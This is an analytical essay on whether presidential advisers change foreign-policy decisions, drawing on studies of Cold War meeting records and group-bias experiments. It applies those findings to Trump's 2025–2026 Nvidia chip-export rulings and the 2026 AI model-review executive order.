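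Jost's theory raises a related problem. He says that leaders choose fragmented systems when they feel threatened at home and care mainly about domestic politics, but such leaders may also start unwise conflicts for domestic reasons. When China invaded Vietnam in 1979, its troops took their immediate objectives but failed to impress Vietnam with China's strength. Deng Xiaoping, who was then consolidating his power, may have ordered the invasion to show that he controlled the army. If so, he may have got what he wanted. Jost thinks this motive unlikely, since Deng was closely involved in planning the war and would have been putting his own position at enormous risk.

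Mastro objects that Jost treats the facts as clearer than they are. Officials can be wrong about an adversary, and a leader may reject accurate reports because they contradict what he already believes. This weakens the claim that better institutions would have prevented a particular war, though such institutions could still make these mistakes less frequent.

The American samples are too small to measure a moderate effect with much confidence. Suppose that good preparation reduces the failure rate from 50 to 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a researcher would need roughly

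(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

crises with good preparation and another 90 with poor preparation. Ratings on a scale contain more information than a simple count of failures, so Herek, Schafer and their colleagues could manage with fewer. But 19, 31 or 39 cases are still not many, especially when several factors compete to explain the result. Small studies that do find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate its size.

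Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. The expert ratings score American interests and international conflict separately because a president can advance American interests while making conflict worse. Jost asks whether a state achieved its objectives, which requires knowing what the leader wanted beforehand. Jiang failed if he expected all four of his demands to be met, but he did better if he mainly wanted to look firm at home without damaging relations with Washington.

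The records also leave out crises that good advice prevented. A leader who hears early that a plan will fail may drop it before any other country notices. Jost's 2018 study partly addresses this gap by looking at how often crises occur, and found that countries with stronger institutions had fewer of them.

Studying more crises will not by itself remove these doubts, because nobody can assign advisory systems to leaders at random. Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by examining what happens inside meetings. The Watson Institute's *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, by Jost and three colleagues, does this for 2,685 American deliberations.

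## Whether advisers change what leaders decide

An adviser can change a decision without improving it, as a defense secretary does when he talks a president into a foolish war. Research on the quality of the decision process therefore leaves open whether it matters who advises the leader.

Many scholars of international relations expect rivalry between states to push any group of officials towards much the same choice, which would leave advisers little influence. Others think the leader's own beliefs determine the decision, since presidents hire their advisers, set the rules for meetings and can ignore the advice. The political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub tested both views in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), using the records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988.

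### The meeting records

Research assistants photographed more than half a million pages in archives and presidential libraries, and the team added records the State Department had published. Of the records, 791 are from formal sessions of the National Security Council and 1,894 are from informal meetings, some between the president and a single adviser. Jost and his colleagues divided the records into 104,504 "speech acts", each one person's uninterrupted words, and identified 1,134 speakers.

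The study covers only meetings that the president attended. It leaves out the sessions that ExComm held without Kennedy in 1962, and the memoranda and telephone calls advisers use to press their case before a meeting. According to the study's appendix, most of the missing council meetings come from the Carter and Reagan years, probably because the government has been slow to declassify them. Eisenhower's administration supplies a third of the records and 44 per cent of the decisions analysed, so the results describe his unusually formal White House better than Reagan's.

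### Estimating who was a hawk

In this research, a hawk is someone who thinks military force is often effective and appropriate, while a dove trusts diplomacy more. Jost and his colleagues could not label advisers by what they argued for in the meetings, because the finding that hawks recommend force would then be true by definition.

They instead used a 1976 survey of American foreign policy elites, with 2,119 responses. Fifteen of its questions measured hawkishness, including ones about using force to contain communism and whether the American effort in Vietnam had been too limited. They trained a machine-learning program to predict the answers from each respondent's gender, decade of birth, education, party, and military or diplomatic service. They then collected the same facts about the 1,134 speakers and used the program to predict how hawkish each of them was. They repeated the procedure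 on 1,000 random resamples of the survey and averaged the predictions.

Democrats were the more hawkish party early in the Cold War and later became the more dovish one, so the researchers adjusted how party affected senior officials' hawkishness scores according to when they served. On a scale from 0 to 1, Admiral Radford, who wanted to bomb the Viet Minh at Dien Bien Phu, scored 0.72, Allen Dulles of the CIA scored 0.54, and Eisenhower scored 0.38.

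The method can misjudge individuals. General Ridgway argued strongly against intervening in Indochina, but he and Radford were serving officers of about the same age, so their biographies give the program little basis for telling them apart. Random errors like this usually make a relationship look weaker than it is. The researchers also reran their main tests allowing for uncertainty in the scores, and the results held.

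### What hawks said and what presidents decided

Advisers could hardly influence presidents in meetings held only to announce decisions. To check whether the meetings did more than that, an assistant read 258 of the records, chosen at random from each administration, and marked every request for information or advice and every disagreement. About a third of the presidents' speech acts asked for something new. Advisers disagreed with someone in 15 per cent of their own speech acts, and 64 per cent of the meetings included some debate.

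Hawks and doves also talked about different things. The researchers counted words associated with five subjects, such as "attack" and "bomb" for military violence or "negotiate" and "treaty" for diplomacy. An average adviser used about 45 diplomacy words per 10,000 spoken at a meeting. The most hawkish speaker in an administration used 33 fewer per 10,000 than the least hawkish. In a separate sample of 425 meetings, researchers marked each call for force or conflict against an adversary. Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to make such a call than those at the 20th.

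To measure the effect on policy, the team identified every decision the president had approved that could have visible consequences, leaving out requests for further study. They found 950 decisions about adversaries and classed 702 as conflictual and 248 as cooperative. Conflictual decisions ranged from lodging a protest or raising military spending to using force.

Jost and his colleagues then estimated how many conflictual decisions a meeting would produce if one factor moved from its lowest to its highest observed value while the others stayed the same. Expressed per 100 meetings, their estimates are:

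| Factor | At its lowest | At its highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average hawkishness of all speakers | 9 | 61 |
| Advisers' hawkishness, weighted by how often each spoke | 14 | 42 |
| American power relative to other countries | 20 | 32 |
| The president's own hawkishness | 26 | 28 |
| Military challenges to the United States in the previous five years | 24 | 25 |

The figures for advisers weighted by how often they spoke are the most relevant, because they exclude the president's own score, which the model controls for separately. In the model, replacing the most dovish set of advisers with the most hawkish triples the expected number of conflictual decisions, from 14 to 42 per 100 meetings, but few real changes of personnel are that large. A rise of *c* in the advisers' weighted score multiplies the expected number by e^(2.98*c*), so a rise of 0.1 increases it by about 35 per cent (95 per cent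 confidence interval roughly 12 to 62 per cent).

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much one adviser might matter. Suppose a president replaces an adviser who scores 0.4 with one who scores 0.7. If the new adviser does a tenth of the talking, as the old one did, the group's score rises by 0.03 and the expected number of conflictual decisions rises by about 9 per cent. If each does half the talking, the expected number rises by about 56 per cent. These figures assume that the advisers cause the difference in decisions.

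The president's own hawkishness made almost no difference, which is hard to believe. This result doesn't show that a president's beliefs don't matter, because only eight presidents served in the period and one unusual president can distort it. In a July 2023 draft of the article, Jost and his colleagues traced the result partly to Eisenhower, who had a dovish score but presided over many conflictual decisions.

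### Did presidents just choose advisers who agreed with them?

Leaders appoint their advisers and decide whom to invite to meetings. If hawkish presidents surround themselves with hawks, the advisers' views may predict policy without affecting it. Da Vinha and Dutton's account of Donald Trump replacing people who challenged him shows how this could happen.

Jost and his colleagues answered this objection partly by comparing meetings within the same administration. A president's lasting beliefs cannot explain why his own meetings turn out differently, and the estimated effect of advisers was almost the same in this comparison. They also controlled for the subjects discussed and the number of participants from each department, because a president planning a military operation will invite more officers.

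Differences between administrations accounted for only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in hawkishness, so most presidents had both hawks and doves around them. Barack Obama, for instance, appointed Hillary Clinton secretary of state although she was more hawkish than he was. In the 2023 draft, the researchers also compared people appointed to senior national security posts with the runners-up for the same jobs, and found that the appointees were not systematically closer to the president in hawkishness. The published article does not include this test.

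A president can still influence a particular meeting by choosing who attends. To avoid this problem, the researchers set the meetings aside and examined 501 months of American foreign policy. The United States entered more military disputes in months when the council's principal members were more hawkish. The effect of advisers appeared both in crises and outside them.

These tests deal well with the simple claim that hawkish presidents hire hawks, but they are weaker against subtler kinds of selection. A president who wants a like-minded secretary of state knows the candidates' opinions as well as their careers, so a score based on biographies may miss the agreement that got someone the job. Presidents also change their minds in office and may then promote advisers who already held the new view.

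The president even has some control over how much each adviser talks. A president who has privately decided on air strikes will ask the generals more questions, which gives hawks more weight in the data. In July 1965, Johnson already intended to approve more troops for Vietnam when his advisers met to debate it. A researcher with only the minutes of those meetings would probably overestimate the influence of advisers who recommended escalation. Counting all speakers equally removes the effect of who talked most, and it also produced a strong relationship. But it cannot show what the president had already decided.

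The research is convincing evidence that the makeup of a president's advisory group predicts his decisions, and fairly good evidence that it changes them. But the research concerns the use of force against Cold War adversaries. Presidents probably have fewer settled opinions about frontier AI models than about the Soviet Union, which should give their advisers more influence. The advisers may also have fewer settled opinions about these models, in which case their careers would be a poor guide to what they recommend.

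### Why more voices may not help

If the people in the room matter, an obvious reform is to invite more of them. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments to find out whether groups correct errors of judgement that individuals make. They tested three biases that can push foreign policy towards conflict:

- **Reactive devaluation:** thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
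- **Intentionality bias:** assuming that someone who caused harm meant to do so.
- **Risk seeking in losses:** gambling to avoid a certain loss.

People facing losses tend to prefer a gamble to a certain loss, even when the expected loss is the same. For example, a president may have to choose between withdrawing from a battle, with a certain loss of 4,000 soldiers, and fighting on, with an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000 and a 20 per cent chance of losing none. The expected loss is 4,000 either way, since 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000.

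Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither a hierarchy nor equal say among members significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer applied the findings to Vladimir Putin, who seemed willing to take greater military risks after his invasion of Ukraine went worse than he had expected. Kertzer did not think group deliberation was likely to restrain him.

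This is a different problem from groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves. Here nobody has the doubt in the first place. Averaging several opinions cancels out personal mistakes but not a mistake that everyone shares. If advisers' estimates of a risk have a shared bias *b* and independent personal errors with standard deviation *s*, the typical error of the average of *n* estimates is

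√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

If advisers share a bias of 10 percentage points and have personal errors of 20 points, one adviser is typically wrong by about 22 points and the average of sixteen advisers by about 11. Adding more advisers cannot bring the typical error below 10. A president who consults five heads of AI companies instead of one may get better technical information, but this does little to reduce any bias that all five share.

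The findings of Kertzer and colleagues are compatible with the evidence from the presidential meetings. Replacing a hawk with a dove changes the balance of opinion in the group, but both may still gamble to avoid a loss. The experiments also covered only three biases and included nothing as elaborate as Eisenhower's Solarium exercise. A larger group may still notice a missing fact or an overlooked option. For these three biases, changing how officials present a choice is probably the safer remedy. A briefing paper could describe the same option by both the lives lost and the lives saved, or present a proposal without saying who made it.

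### What different departments know

The presidential meetings suggest that officials' positions depend on more than the department they represent. Cyrus Vance and Alexander Haig both served as secretary of state, but Haig scored as much more hawkish. This counts against the strong version of the old saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit, which implies that any defense secretary would argue for the Pentagon. Departments still mattered after the researchers controlled for hawkishness. Each additional participant from the Defense Department was associated with about 14 per cent more conflictual decisions, while additional State Department officials made no clear difference.

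One possible reason is that departments supply different kinds of information. Schub notes in *Informing the Leader* that leaders in a crisis have little time and must rely on advisers who run large organisations to collect information. Because those organisations specialise, some advisers, typically diplomats, focus on an adversary's political characteristics, such as its willingness to fight, while others focus on its military strength, which is easier to assess. An adviser's position therefore affects both what the advice is about and how uncertain it sounds.

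A leader who gives more weight to confident advice will tend to favour advice about what is easier to measure, even if the decision depends on something harder to judge. Before the Bay of Pigs, American officials could estimate the size of Castro's army and militia but had much less basis for judging whether Cubans would rise against him. In October 1962, General Sweeney could tell Kennedy roughly how an air strike would go, while Llewellyn Thompson, the former ambassador in Moscow, had the harder job of predicting how Khrushchev would respond.

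Schub's argument supports adding people to a meeting when they know about something the others do not, which is a better reason than the general hope that larger groups are wiser. When the decision is whether to release a model, the company may have exact scores from its own tests, while nobody can say with much precision what criminals or foreign governments would do with the model. An official who studies those groups may sound vague beside the company's engineers but still tell the leader something more important.

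### Advisers whose support a leader needs

Advisers can also influence a leader they have not persuaded. *The Role of Advisors*, a 2025 chapter by Jost, Kertzer, Min and Schub summarised by the China and the World Program, lists political pressure as a source of influence alongside advice and control of the agenda. A general or cabinet secretary can do a president serious damage by leaking, resigning or publicly criticising a decision.

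The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders has made this bargaining central to her work. She argues that senior advisers are political allies as well as sources of information, and that leaders have to give them something in return for their support. This may be a change in the policy, a say in how the government carries it out, or help with something else the adviser wants. Johnson's decision of July 1965 can be read this way. He had strong reason to avoid an open quarrel with the military, and he gave his commander in Vietnam enough troops to prevent one. But he also did not want to lose South Vietnam, so bargaining is at most part of the explanation.

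The need for political support also gives leaders a reason to appoint people who disagree with them. A dovish president who makes peace with an adversary is harder to accuse of weakness if a known hawk in the cabinet approves. The hawk can therefore ask for concessions in return for approval. Heads of AI companies may have similar leverage without holding office, because they can publicly praise or attack a president and choose where to invest.

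Minutes are a poor record of this kind of influence, since neither side needs to mention the threat. Better information may not reduce it, because a president can understand that an adviser is wrong and still decide that an open break would be worse than a concession.

Jost and his colleagues used the presidential meetings to test two of Saunders's ideas. The first is that experienced leaders are harder to sway. George W. Bush and his father relied on many of the same officials, and Saunders argues that the son's inexperience made those officials' biases more damaging. The second is that advisers have less influence when they and the leader are both doves. They found that neither a gap in experience nor a gap in hawkishness between presidents and their advisers significantly changed the advisers' effect. They had only eight presidents to compare, so the test could easily have missed a real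 difference.

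## Selling advanced Nvidia chips to China, 2025–2026

The records that Jost and his colleagues studied end in 1988. President Trump's decisions on AI chips provide far fewer cases to compare, but they are directly about AI. Between April and December 2025, he ruled four times on whether Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, could sell particular models to China. His senior officials argued together against the sale before one of these decisions, and he met privately with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before another.

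The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export limits. The H200 is a much stronger chip from the same generation, Hopper. The next generation, Blackwell, is more powerful still.

Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to send restricted chips to China. Officials applying a presumption of denial refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. In a case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the quantity and the safeguards. The departments of Defense, State and Energy normally take part in the decision too.

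### The case for selling and the case against

Huang's main argument, in his written evidence to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), is that America gains when the world builds its AI on American technology. He argues that if Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will buy Chinese ones and help those suppliers improve. He said in an interview that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its products, as reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. Nvidia also has a financial interest in selling to China. Huang puts the Chinese market it has left behind at about $100 billion a year, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*.

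Opponents of the sales fear that the Chinese military will use the chips and that Chinese companies will train rival models on them. According to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), the White House's top science official accused the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026 of building its Kimi model by training it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation, and said Moonshot had probably used Nvidia chips to do it. Both parties share this worry. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, both treat the flow of advanced chips to China as a threat to national security.

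The case for a ban depends largely on how many good chips China can make. If it can make enough, a ban reduces Nvidia's sales and adds little security. If it cannot, every chip sold gives Chinese developers computing power they would otherwise lack. Huang's claim that China already has enough chips weakens the military objection, but it also weakens his argument about dependence, because a country with enough chips of its own does not need Nvidia. The claim may also be wrong. Exporters applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China in about six months, which suggests strong demand, although companies may apply for more than they expect to sell.

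A well-informed president could reasonably decide either way, so a decision in Nvidia's favour is not by itself evidence that Huang's access caused it.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

The administration banned exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025), the administration attributed the reversal to a deal under which Nvidia would get licences and the government would get 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Nvidia's rival AMD accepted similar terms.

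There is less evidence about who persuaded Trump in this case than for the later decisions. *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026) reports that Huang first got to know Trump that year over dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida, but does not connect the dinner with either H20 decision. Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Nvidia, such as the trade talks then under way with Beijing.

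Officials have not published any reassessment they may have made of the military risk between April and July. The payment could not have reduced that risk. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said at the time that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

The deal also lacked a legal mechanism. Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told congressional investigators under oath in December 2026 that the company had never paid the 15 per cent. Gooding (2026), in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*, quotes his reasons: no statute or regulation required the payment, the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Teter was stating his company's position, and government lawyers may have read the law differently. Still, the administration announced the payment before writing any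 rule for collecting it, and a routine legal review should have prevented that.

### Blackwell and the meeting with Xi

Trump then hinted for months that he might let Nvidia sell China a downgraded Blackwell chip (The Wire China, 2025). He was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October. According to a summary by The Decoder, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang had personally urged Trump to relax the limits and that Trump planned to raise Huang's request at the meeting.

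Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials objected to the sales while preparing for Trump's meeting with Xi. They told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres, according to the Journal's *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*, republished by Magzter. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also opposed the sales. Trump faced "nearly unified opposition from his top advisers", according to Mint's copy of the report, and decided not to discuss the chips with Xi.

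This was an argument among cabinet members before a summit, not a review of a licence application. But the secretary whose department issues the licences took part, and several senior officials argued against a proposal that the president was known to like.

The account comes from unnamed officials, who may have wanted credit for winning. Trump confirmed only the outcome, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's access to China in general but not Blackwell, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025). He may also have felt less need to offer Blackwell because the United States was already preparing other concessions in return for Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets.

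### The H200

Within a month officials were discussing the H200 instead. Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025) reports that on 24 November Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself. Some White House officials still had security concerns, according to The National (2025).

On 3 December Trump met Nvidia's Jensen Huang to discuss export controls, a source told Reuters (*Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls*, 2025). Huang also met Republican senators behind closed doors that day (Brown, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*, 2025). Soon afterwards Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

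Huang later said under oath that Trump had asked for 50 per cent of the proceeds for the government, Huang had suggested 15, and Trump had decided on 25. Teter remembered such discussions a little differently. He said Trump was "casting around" among rates from 5 to 25 per cent, and Huang explained what each would do to the business.

The formal rule followed in January 2026, when the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial for H200 exports with case-by-case review and added security requirements. The government collected its 25 per cent as a tariff by routing the chips through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This may have been a way to get around the ban on export taxes.

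Commerce officials therefore decided which buyers could have the chips and on what conditions, after the president had decided to allow sales. Nvidia was involved at this stage too. The chairmen of the two House committees investigating the company said it had helped Chinese firms such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions.

From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested, or 26 per cent, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Nearly 580,000 were H200s. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 272,000, or 31 per cent of the approvals, for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former official,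 said this called into question whether Commerce had conducted any serious security review.

His criticism is persuasive, but the figures are ambiguous. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) points out that the department did not approve most of the chips companies asked for, and that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after they had their licences. Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions.

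### The policy in December 2026

A Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity of the approved chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This was partly because of Beijing, which had already warned Chinese firms about buying the H20. In August it was letting in H200s only case by case, under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of the chips each buyer was allowed under American rules had to stay outside mainland China.

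Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The government's 25 per cent share would be about $600 million. In mid-November Huang resigned after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. His temporary replacement, Colette Kress, announced on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to the Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

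The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The rule allowing H200 licences remains in force, so Nvidia could apply to resume sales. Sales of Blackwell chips to China are still ruled out, although Huang told House investigators that they would be good for America. Trump has also said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, in which case he would be ruling on the exports of a company his government partly owned.

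### Access or argument

Huang lost the argument over Blackwell in October 2025 and won the one over the H200 in December. Several things had changed in between.

| | Blackwell, October | H200, December |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | Nvidia's newest generation, downgraded | An older generation |
| Huang's access | Lobbied Trump personally | Met Trump on 3 December |
| Senior officials | Nearly united against | Some concerned, no report of a united front |
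| Talks with Xi | About to begin | Just concluded |
| Payment to the government | None reported | 25 per cent |

Huang could reach Trump both times, so the level of agreement among senior officials explains the different results better than access alone. When the officials agreed, they stopped a sale that Trump was inclined to allow, but he went ahead when they were less united.

But the chip had also changed, from Blackwell to the H200. An official who thought Blackwell too dangerous might have accepted the H200 as a compromise that kept China a generation behind. In that case, the October argument had a lasting effect by moving Trump to a weaker chip, and December was less of a victory for Huang than it looked. The summit offers another explanation, since Trump may have allowed the H200 partly to stay on good terms with Beijing.

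Huang's access to Trump probably affected the price. He bargained with Trump directly, and by Huang's account the government's share ended at half of what Trump first wanted. It is less certain that Huang changed the decision to sell. Trump had been considering such sales for months and, Huang said, saw them as an opportunity for the United States, so he could have approved the H200 without the meeting.

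The private conversations made the decision process worse, even if the decision was right. In October, Rubio and his colleagues could respond to Huang's arguments before Trump acted on them. When Huang spoke to Trump alone, nobody was there to question his claims about Huawei's output or the value of the Chinese market, and he had a large financial interest in both.

### What Huang's testimony adds

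Huang returned to his job on 23 November with Trump's help. He gave House investigators a long interview on 1 December and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later.

Most of what Huang revealed about his access came from the House interview. *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. He said that before October 2026 he had spoken to Trump only a handful of times in a year, usually by telephone. This seems to conflict with the Journal's report that the two spoke often. When Trump called, Huang generally went somewhere he could talk alone. He routinely deleted his messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any from Trump or Lutnick. The meeting records used in the study of presidential advisers would not include such calls,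 and any messages from Trump or Lutnick may also be gone.

Jensen Huang denied that Chinese officials or Alice Huang had asked him to lobby Trump for chip sales. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia. The interview can't settle everything, because he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Before the interview, the White House emailed his lawyers to urge thoughtful answers, but the lawyers said it had not told him to withhold anything.

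Senators heard that Trump telephoned Huang twice during Huang's 11 days out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Trump gave his own reason to CNBC, saying "We have to protect our geniuses" (transcribed in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). Huang also confirmed to the senators that Nvidia had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom. He had told the House that the White House asked for the money but that the request did not come from Trump.

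His most important admission about the policy was that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Opponents of the sales can argue that the US government cannot control where the chips end up. Supporters can reply that a ban drives buyers to smugglers, while licensed sales at least come with conditions and a named customer.

Lutnick could explain some of what is still unknown about how Trump decided, since he reportedly opposed the Blackwell sale and was also in contact with Huang. The Senate committee has called him to testify on 17 December. He will also face questions about a CBS News report that he and a senior colleague blocked scrutiny of companies suspected of smuggling chips to China. He has dismissed the report as "fake news".

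## The American model-review order and industry accord of 2026

Jensen Huang lobbied Trump about what his own company could sell, and in 2026 the heads of AI companies also influenced how closely the government would supervise their models. Officials had written an executive order on reviewing frontier models, but objections from outside the government led Trump to cancel the signing at the last moment, on 21 May. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. On 29 September he signed a safety accord with the industry, reportedly drafted by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

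### Mythos and the May draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company would not release it publicly. Anthropic shared it with the US government and a small group of technology companies and banks so they could fix their systems before criminals had a similar tool. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding companies to the group. The White House did not examine OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 as closely, although that model was almost as capable. The government was therefore already controlling access to one model, without published rules.

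Officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating an order. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading model testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where companies already voluntarily submitted models. The intelligence agencies also wanted to lead the testing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested that the government might license models much as it approves new drugs. Chief of staff Susie Wiles replied on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

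The negotiators settled on a voluntary review, in which a company could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". Anthropic and OpenAI supported this. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other supporters of the president wanted him to require government approval for powerful models before release. The day before the planned signing, *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the order would not say what should happen if a review found a model dangerous.

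### The calls before the signing

David Sacks had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto "czar" in late March but still advised him. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, reported that he took part in a review of the order that week and that White House officials expected him to support it. Their account, together with Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, gives the following sequence:

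- **19 May:** The White House describes the order to industry officials. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would decide which models it covers.
- **20 May:** The White House invites the leaders of five AI companies to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks begins to raise objections.
- **21 May:** Sacks telephones Trump in the morning. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already in the air, the White House calls it off.
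- **1 June:** Senior officials meet to discuss a revised order, and Trump approves it that night.
- **2 June:** Aides finish the wording in the morning, and Trump signs.

A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". Sacks reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating and that pre-release reviews would slow them down and help China. He also feared that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory. He did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

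Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles are much less certain. Semafor named both men among those who had persuaded the White House, and reported that they had appealed to supporters of faster AI development at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The Washington Post also attributed the reversal to last-minute calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Musk said this was false. He wrote that he still did not know what the order contained, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterwards.

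Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The White House cancelled the ceremony that same Thursday, so the timing does not settle the dispute.

Trump publicly cited the American lead over China as a reason for the delay, but one of Axios's sources said he "just hates regulation". Four people told Cai and colleagues that the guest list also contributed to the delay, because several chief executives could not come at such short notice.

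If Trump disliked the order from the start, Sacks may only have given him a reason to do what he already wanted. But Trump approved nearly the same order eleven days later, so his dislike of regulation cannot be the whole explanation.

Wiles led the effort to revive the order, with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Aides saw Trump as perhaps the biggest obstacle. "Resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes," an official says in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not delay an order indefinitely, because their models were becoming more powerful. Wiles and Bessent attended the meeting on 1 June, and Sacks joined by phone. According to WIRED, Trump agreed because he felt enough of the industry would accept a 30-day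 review.

### What changed between the versions

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the full May draft, and the signed order is on the White House website. Much of both texts concerns the government's own defences, including better protection for federal networks and a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws. Apart from small changes of wording, the two versions differ in only two places.

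| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a company shares the model with other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Whom the Commerce Department contributes to the consultations | The director of its standards institute | The secretary of commerce, through that director |
| Who decides which models the order covers | The director of the NSA | The same |
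| Whether companies must take part | No | No |
| Compulsory licensing of new models | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Who leads the clearinghouse | The Treasury | The same |
| Time allowed for designing the review | 60 days | 60 days |
| What happens if a review finds a model dangerous | Not stated | Not stated |

The 90 days in the May draft were a maximum, and participation was voluntary, so a company could have offered two weeks or nothing. In both the draft and the order, the period ends when the company shares the model with other trusted partners, not when the model reaches the public, as many news reports said. Those partners might then use the model for weeks before anyone else could, and the order does not limit that stage.

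*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured both the shorter period and a voluntary framework, which some people had wanted to make mandatory. It also reports that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for the clause on licensing. But the May draft had already made the review voluntary and included the licensing clause word for word. Neither provision therefore resulted from the cancellation, though Sacks and Baasch may have secured them earlier or stopped others from removing them in June.

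In a post quoted by the conservative site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), Sacks also wrote that participants had agreed to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not minor updates. That agreement does not appear in the order, which leaves the threshold to the director of the NSA, so officials could abandon it without amending the order.

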